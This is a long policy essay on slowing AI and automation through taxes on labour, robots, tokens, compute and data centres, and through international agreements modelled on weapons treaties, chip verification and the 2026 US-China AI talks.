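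| Tax rates | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of machine | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $42,000 | $54,000 | Worker |
| Labour 30%, machine 5% | $60,000 | $54,600 | Machine |
| Labour 30%, machine 26.65% | $60,000 | $58,400 | Machine |
| Labour 18.22%, machine 26.65% | $51,400 | $58,400 | Worker |
| Labour 30%, machine 5%, plus a 10.15% automation tax | $60,000 | $60,200 | Worker |

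The tax on capital makes little difference because it falls only on the investors' return, whereas the tax on labour falls on the whole wage. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best rates would be 26.65 per cent on capital and 18.22 per cent on labour. In this example, raising the capital rate alone doesn't save the worker's job, but changing both rates does. So does an automation tax of 10.15 per cent, the best level in their model if the other rates stay as they were in the 2010s. This tax would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage, so a steel mill wouldn't pay it on a furnace.

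In their model, firms automate some tasks even though doing so barely saves them any money. Society gains almost nothing from the machine but loses the work of anyone who stays unemployed. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that this ignores what displaced workers do next. A self-checkout machine may not make a cashier more productive, but the cashier can do other useful work. The disagreement is largely about how quickly displaced workers find other jobs, which probably varies a lot between towns.

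Even on Acemoglu and colleagues' own figures, the slowdown would be modest. Moving both rates to their best levels would raise employment by about 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent. The automation tax alone would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. These are one-off changes, while machines keep getting cheaper. Software prices fell by about 1.6 per cent a year in the data they used, and at that rate a 10.15 per cent tax delays the automation of a marginal task by six years. If the price of an AI service falls by two-thirds every year, the same tax delays it by about a month.

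These tax rates also apply only loosely to AI, because a firm that rents a chatbot doesn't own a machine. It deducts the bill from its profits, as it does wages, but owes no payroll tax on it. The owner of the data centre gets the depreciation allowances.

### Should a robot tax be permanent?

If the main tax rates were already optimal, Acemoglu and colleagues' model would give no reason to tax automation. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find a reason in inequality. Their paper *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, first circulated in 2017, models people who choose an occupation when young and can't change it later. Cheap robots lower the wages of people already in routine jobs, and a robot tax protects these workers until they retire. Young people can anticipate automation and train for other work, so the best robot tax is zero once the older workers have retired.

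Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), stress that a government can already help people who lose out to robots through income tax. A robot tax is then worth having only if it narrows the wage gap enough to justify the lost output. The right rate depends on how much one more robot widens the gap, which may be very little even when the gap is already wide. Using estimates of how robots had affected American wages, Costinot and Werning found that the best tax was a few per cent at most, and that it could fall even as automation spread and inequality grew.

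These economists reach different answers largely because they have different goals. Acemoglu and colleagues want more employment, Guerreiro and colleagues want to protect a generation of workers who can no longer switch occupations, and Costinot and Werning want to reduce inequality at the lowest cost. None of their models includes the risk that a machine might injure people who have never worked near it.

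### Pricing a disaster that may never come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) does include such a danger. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and by then some industries won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will prove harmful, but every year without a disaster makes people more confident that it won't. An industry should switch once the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it.

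To illustrate, they assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, a 20-year average wait before the harm appears, and a 50 per cent chance that an industry can't switch back. They also assume damage of one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, adoption across all industries should ideally take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. With fast growth, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

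Left alone, companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this in a given industry is

tax = *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (*δ* − *γ*) × *Q* / (*ρ* − *g*)

Here *μ* is the current chance that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the industry gets stuck. *Q* is the industry's output with the new technology, *δ* is the damage to society as a multiple of that output, and *γ* is the part of that damage that falls on the companies. The discount rate is *ρ*, and *g* is the new technology's growth rate, a different quantity from the *g* in the delay formula.

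Suppose misuse would cost society four times an industry's output, and the companies would bear half of that cost. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers and the slower growth rate, the tax is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.014, or about 71 per cent of output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of harm has fallen to about 8 per cent and the tax to about 30 per cent of output. With the faster growth rate, the initial tax would be five times output, which amounts to a ban. The formula is too sensitive to the growth forecast for a finance ministry to use it to set a rate, but it suggests that a tax large enough to price a disaster would be much larger than the levies legislators usually propose.

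In this model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes. If they learn mainly by using the technology, they will learn little while it is kept out of every industry. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it might then be better to experiment with it in a few industries.

### When a ban by sector works better

Setting a separate tax for each industry requires detailed knowledge of the damage the technology might do there. A single rate is simpler, but it can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology. Suppose that AI-generated disinformation on social media could do damage worth five times the industry's output, and that the platforms would bear damage equal to their output. In hospitals, AI could do damage worth twice the industry's output, and the hospitals would bear damage worth one and a half times their output. Platforms face less of a loss relative to output,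 so they adopt AI first. A uniform tax would delay adoption in both industries, but platforms would still adopt it before hospitals.

A temporary ban can reverse the order in which industries adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with low potential damage are free to adopt it while more dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some such rule is always better than doing nothing if companies bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a tax is better still. A uniform tax is enough alone only when the industries that could do the most harm to society also have the most to lose themselves. The government still has to know roughly which industries are dangerous, as European legislators did when they chose the AI Act's high-risk uses.

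Limits also do well in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which models a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits while deciding whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. The rule with the best guaranteed result leaves additional research untaxed up to a hard quota. Below the quota, the developer stays as responsive as possible to what it discovers.

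Martin Weitzman made an older, general argument for limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He showed that a regulator who is unsure how companies will respond should prefer a limit to a tax when harm rises steeply with the amount of an activity. A tax set too low could let companies go well past the dangerous point. A mistaken limit might be needlessly expensive, but the regulator at least knows how much activity it allows.

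### From Seoul to Washington

Governments have rarely tried to slow a technology through tax reform. In 2017 South Korea announced what newspapers called the world's first robot tax. The measure cut a tax credit for companies that invested in automation by up to two percentage points, so a company buying a machine for 100 million won lost at most 2 million won. Faivre and Cen mention research suggesting that the policy might create jobs cost-effectively. South Korea still went from about 710 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 to about 1,010 in 2023, the most in the world, though it might have had even more without the cut.

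American politicians made several larger proposals in 2026.

| Sponsor | What would change |
|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar | AI companies pay tax on tokens or revenue, to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment |
| Representative Andrea Salinas | Data centres pay 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centres pay a low single-digit percentage of gross revenue |
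| Senator Mark Warner | AI data centres lose the immediate deduction of their full cost unless they meet a high environmental standard |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Large AI companies make a one-time payment in stock to a public fund |

Casar's bill, described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), is meant to pay for the effects of AI. Salinas's tax, described in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, would do little to slow data-centre construction. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would owe about $88 million, but it costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. The tax would add less than 1 per cent to the price of renting a chip at around $2 an hour.

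Wyden's tax could have more effect, because a tax on gross revenue ignores costs. At a rate of 3 per cent, a data centre with $100 million in revenue and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million, more than its entire profit. Michel (2026) warns of this danger in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. The tax would hit the least profitable centres hardest, regardless of what their chips were used for.

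Raising the ordinary tax on company profits would do little for now to slow the leading developers. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Their suppliers and backers are profitable, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is about a tenth of the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Ending the breaks might therefore slow construction somewhat, although some of the breaks are not for AI.

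Congress seems unlikely to pass any of this. In September 2026, Leddy reported in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that congressional Republicans had been largely quiet about new AI taxes. States have moved faster. Faivre and Cen say that Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

### What counts as one robot?

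A tax on automation or AI needs a precise definition of what is taxed. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, asks, "What counts as one robot?" A company can replace workers with a spreadsheet, which is harder to count than a robot arm. The Tax Foundation reports that Warner's proposal defines an AI data centre as one that uses at least 20 per cent of its capacity for AI, so an owner could try to fall outside the definition by staying at 19 per cent. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI use if the results later help train a model.

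Tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, look easier to tax because AI companies already charge for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on the customer's bill. But the same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. A company could also under-report its tokens or secretly answer with a cheaper model.

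Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check a company's token count against their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make the first two methods reliable, so for now a token tax would need audits, the most intrusive of the three.

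Compute may be easier to audit than tokens. A compute tax would charge for floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that chips perform. But if a company learned to produce the same website with half the calculations, it would pay half the compute tax while displacing just as much work, whereas a token tax would stay the same.

The best tax design for raising revenue may be a poor one for slowing automation. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Future tax policy*, want governments to distinguish final AI services from AI used in production. Irwin and colleagues would tax only the final services, to avoid discouraging investment. That is sensible for raising revenue, but an employer who bought a chatbot to replace clerks would not pay the tax.

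### Lost output and relocation

Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and send investment abroad while doing little for workers. People who want slower adoption accept some lost output, but a general tax applies equally to a hospital that reads scans with AI and a firm that uses it to mass-produce fake reviews. The hospital might stop using AI first if its budget is tighter.

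How easily companies can escape a tax depends on what is taxed. A developer can avoid a tax on data centres by building in another country, if it can get chips and power there. It can't avoid a token tax this way, because it would owe the tax wherever its customers are. But a token tax may hurt those customers. A report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, described in The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026), warns that if Britain acted alone, British companies would pay a tax on AI that their foreign rivals didn't. Britain would also have to ask American and Chinese developers to submit to continuous audits for the benefit of its treasury.

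Those developers' governments might object. When European countries taxed digital services, most of the companies affected were American, and the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries, such as the EU, could resist such pressure better than a single country.

### Who still gets the capability?

A domestic tax on use can slow a technology at home while barely affecting who can obtain a dangerous capability. A criminal can avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on private hardware, while a bank that buys AI services through ordinary channels pays it. Irwin and colleagues count such self-hosted models among the main unsolved problems for a token tax. AISI's long simulated attack cost $1.19 a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a 10 per cent tax would add only 12 cents even if the criminal paid it. The tax might do more to discourage a hospital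 from using AI to find flaws in its own software than to discourage the criminal.

In 1934 the United States tried to keep machine guns from criminals by taxing transfers at $200, roughly the price of a Thompson submachine gun. Congress never raised the tax, and inflation has removed about 95 per cent of its value. Gangsters were unlikely to pay it anyway. But the law also required owners to register their guns, which may have done more than the tax to keep track of the weapons.

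A tax on large training runs could affect the development of dangerous capabilities because it would apply before anyone had a model to copy. Few companies do such runs, and cloud providers already record how much compute their customers use and for what type of work. The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. A developer with a fixed budget who faces a 10 per cent tax can buy 1/1.1 of the compute it planned. If its compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute it needs threefold a year, the tax delays it by ln 1.1 / ln 15 years, or about 13 days. A 100 per cent tax delays it by three months, and a ten-month delay would require a 900 per cent tax.

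Even these estimates of the delay could be too high, since a company that expects enormous profits can raise more money. Developers could also train models just below the threshold at which the tax begins. A delay for American developers would reduce their lead over Chinese ones unless China imposed a similar tax. If American developers stayed ahead, though, the tax might also delay developers who learn from their models.

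A government could instead charge for the risk of each training run. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion implies a charge of $10 billion. The company would pay before anything went wrong, whereas a court can collect damages only afterwards, and only up to what the company is worth. But nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster. An official who thought it was one in a million would charge $10 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. It might be more practical to lower the charge for developers whose model weights survive a serious attempt at theft, because an auditor can test that.

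Taxes on chips can also reach users abroad, as the 25 per cent fee on H200s sold to China does. A buyer that pays the whole fee from a fixed budget gets a fifth fewer chips. That is a delay of between two and three months if better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year and the buyer's compute doesn't otherwise grow. The fee is smaller than the premium on smuggled servers, so buyers still have a reason to use the legal route, where officials can see what they bought. But the government collects the fee only on sales it approves, so if it came to rely on the money, it would have a reason to approve sales it ought to refuse.

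## Can rival states agree on restraint?

A tax, licence or pause in one country leaves its rivals free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these rough guesses, China's participation would make the pause last about four times as long.

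An agreement lasts only if it serves each side's interests, because no court can make a great power keep a promise. The parties have to define what they are giving up precisely enough that both can recognise cheating. They also need a way to check compliance, or each will suspect the other and prepare to cheat first. When one party cheats, the others need a response that harms it more than the cheating helped it.

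### Three weapons treaties

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues compared the purposes, powers, governance and non-compliance cases of security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology. One of their main lessons for AI is that strong verification is important. The three best-known treaties differ most in their approach to verification.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) |
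|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared interest** | Fewer nuclear rivals, plus civilian nuclear help | Few armies still valued the weapons | Few armies valued the weapons |
| **Object** | Bomb material, measured in kilograms | Listed chemicals, and any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | Germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose |
| **Verification** | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors from a dedicated organisation in The Hague | None |
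| **Response to breach** | Report to the UN Security Council | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN | Complaint to the Security Council |

Nuclear material is unusually easy to define and count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and its inspectors check whether that much has gone missing. But in the 1980s inspectors looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere, sometimes in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. In 1997 the agency introduced a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

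In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples. The country still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, because nobody had found a response that was both strong enough to stop it and safe enough to use.

The chemical treaty has achieved more disarmament than the other two. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, over 72,000 tonnes in total. But Syria, which joined in 2013, gave up the weapons it declared and went on gassing its own people. Members suspended its voting rights only in 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

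The biological treaty bans germs based on their purpose, which is hard to inspect because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. After signing it, the Soviet Union built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Belfield recalls that American drug companies had lobbied against inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. American chemical companies, by contrast, had supported the chemical treaty, partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out.

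Inspectors can count advanced AI chips, as they can measure stocks of uranium. But as with germs, the same chips can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, such as running a hospital's software or training a dangerous model, and inspectors can tell which only by checking how the chips are used.

### Access in return for inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection. In return, they can get reactors, fuel and training for civilian use. The IAEA has to promote nuclear energy as well as police it, so most countries have a reason to work with the agency even if they resent its inspectors.

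Gallagher and colleagues at CISSM call this kind of arrangement cooperative management, and they found it formally weaker than denial but longer lasting. This may be partly because members would lose benefits by leaving, whereas a country under an embargo has already lost them. But governments probably choose cooperation in the easier cases, where they already want much the same thing. An arrangement can also last without working, as the Biological Weapons Convention did while the Soviet Union was violating it.

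Offering a state access to trade can also delay its ability to build a weapon. In 2015 Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Such an agreement therefore depends as much on the state that grants access as on the state that accepts inspection.

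### An agency and a chip treaty

Belfield proposes copying the nuclear arrangement in two parts. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance, and help its members share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that don't meet those standards.

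The agreement would need active help from only a few governments. Each nuclear dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are handled by only one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. These chips are also hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date within a few years, so a country that broke the rules and lost access to new supplies would soon be left with outdated chips.

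Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it. The chip could also help prove its location. An inspector's computer would send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A stricter design would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new electronic permit.

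Critics of a nuclear-style agency object that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and that software can't be inspected like uranium. Belfield answers that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that inspectors would watch the training run, which needs a huge and visible data centre. Watching training runs works for future models but doesn't help with the weights of existing ones, which, unlike uranium, anyone can copy.

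The larger difficulty is China, which Belfield thinks would probably stay outside the proposed agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. Without China, the scheme would mostly govern American allies and buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls don't, but China could decline. The agency might also grow too slowly, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for full inspections.

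### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose a treaty led by the two rivals, the United States and China. Their November 2025 draft aims to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to make it safe. The two countries would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

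The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below the compute used to train some well-known open models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems.

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it runs at perhaps 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would take about 18 days to reach the level of computation the treaty would monitor, and five years to reach the level it would ban. A hundred such groups connected over the internet could reach the banned level in 18 days, for about $50 million, if somebody found an efficient way to connect them. The treaty would therefore restrict research that undermines monitoring, and Scher gives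 methods for training on scattered chips as an example.

It would also restrict research on better algorithms. If new methods kept cutting the compute required threefold a year, in about four years a run of 10²² operations would match a run of 10²⁴ today. At tenfold a year, that would take two years.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors and some danger of authoritarian abuse. They accept these because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. The treaty's weakest point is that it depends on governments sharing an interest in restraint, and a government that puts the danger much lower has little reason to sign.

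### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint that doesn't require rival states to trust each other. They argue that a state about to gain a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, through strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would also keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage wouldn't deter.

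Sabotage would give states a way to respond to violations, which most treaties lack, and it doesn't require a rival's consent. But each state would still need to know how close its rival is to a breakthrough. A breakthrough in AI training might not be visible from space the way a missile launch is, and nobody has defined the point at which sabotage becomes justified. A state that misjudges its rival's progress could start a war by sabotaging an ordinary commercial model.

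Sabotage also tends to delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with the secret enrichment effort that inspectors later missed. A country that expected attacks on its data centres might likewise hide or bury them, making it harder for its rival to see what it was doing.

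The threat might be more useful as a reason to negotiate. Scher and colleagues' treaty also allows its members to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort, but only after they have agreed on what is forbidden and set up ways to look for it.

### What could inspectors find?

| Proposal | What somebody would have to verify | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | That developers meet the agreed standards and report their largest training runs | Mostly up to national governments |
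| Secure Chips Agreement | Where advanced chips are, and whether the importing country complies | No more chips |
| Treaty against premature superintelligence | Where nearly all AI chips are, what they are doing, and that nobody does banned research | Sanctions, visa bans and finally disruption |
| Deterrence by sabotage | How close a rival is to a decisive lead | Cyberattack or physical strike |

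Declared data centres are easier to inspect than secret ones, but random checks can still miss small-scale tampering. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and has tampered with the monitoring on 10,000 of them. An inspector who tests 50 chips at random has only about a 1 in 200 chance of missing all the tampered ones. If the operator has tampered with only 16, the inspector has less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding any. Sampling declared chips cannot detect chips in a secret building.

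In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher examines 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing banned research and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find them. He suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and paying rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. For known developers, he prefers software that scans their code and their use of AI models, and alerts human inspectors only when it finds something suspicious.

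One proposal would limit what a secret AI laboratory could do with its discoveries. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and stop any run that used an unfamiliar method. A laboratory might still invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use the world's large data centres to train a leading model with it.

Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be. Whistleblower channels and interviews could start quickly, but much of the technology for checking what chips are doing needs more research. Verification that might work now could also be much weaker in a few years. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project would need chips but few people, and fewer insiders could expose it.

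*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into chips, such as a cap on how many operations they can contribute to a training run, to reduce reliance on catching violators. It would also lower the legal compute threshold whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than before. But the paper concedes that some of the hardware isn't ready, and the hardware would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

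Chinese officials may also distrust location checks built into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Chinese inspectors could see a location check as a spying device even if it reassured American inspectors. Both governments would probably have to examine the design, and perhaps the factory.

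Cold War negotiators often got round such problems by limiting only what they could check from outside. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground ones, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Belfield notes that they relied on satellites and other intelligence to verify the weapons limits of the early 1970s. An early AI agreement might cover only very large data centres, which satellites can find, although satellite images can't show how the chips inside are being used.

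### Where the talks stand

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the United States and China discuss AI regularly but have not agreed to limit it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of trade talks. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

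On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to slowing development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

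The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, announcing that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

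Bessent's version covers more than the Biden agreement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks include it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Both governments have an interest in the understanding, but neither has explained how anyone would check compliance, and so far it doesn't clearly define what it restricts or how either side would respond to a breach.

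The next round of the US-China AI dialogue is set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out a treaty like Scher and colleagues' while he is in office.

An alert channel could still be a useful start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August. But they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and an AI agreement that took nine years might cover technology that was already obsolete.

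### Can the United States deny China chips and ask for its help?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures.

Some people think US export controls give Washington something to bargain with. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". That gives Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. China also held back from retaliating. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that on 24 November China extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals.

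But an asset helps in bargaining only if its owner will trade it, and American officials haven't publicly offered more chips in return for inspection. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the chip limits would stay. The asset may also be losing value. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while China builds its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind.

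The opposing view is that denying a rival technology destroys the trust an agreement needs. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington must take concrete steps to deal with the friction it has introduced (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Washington also distrusts Beijing. On 30 November, American agencies warned that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

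Export controls haven't stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking, but the controls would make inspection harder. Almost every serious proposal begins with a list of who has which chips. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips, so an honest Chinese list would show American investigators where to look for them. China would be unlikely to provide one without an amnesty. If controls also speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, inspectors will eventually have to count chips from factories that no American ally supplies.

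The Cold War suggests that rival states can withhold technology from each other and still cooperate to keep it from other countries. In the 1970s the United States withheld computers from the Soviet Union through CoCom while working with the Soviets to keep enrichment plants from other countries. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, and they could cooperate without trusting each other with their own secrets.

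The closest equivalent for AI may be an agreement not to publish the weights of models that could help terrorists. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear such models, and publication is easy to detect. They would have to agree on a test for dangerous capability. Chinese developers would also give up more than American ones, because they publish most of the best open models. Such an agreement would slow proliferation without slowing either country's most advanced research, which is probably why both could accept it.
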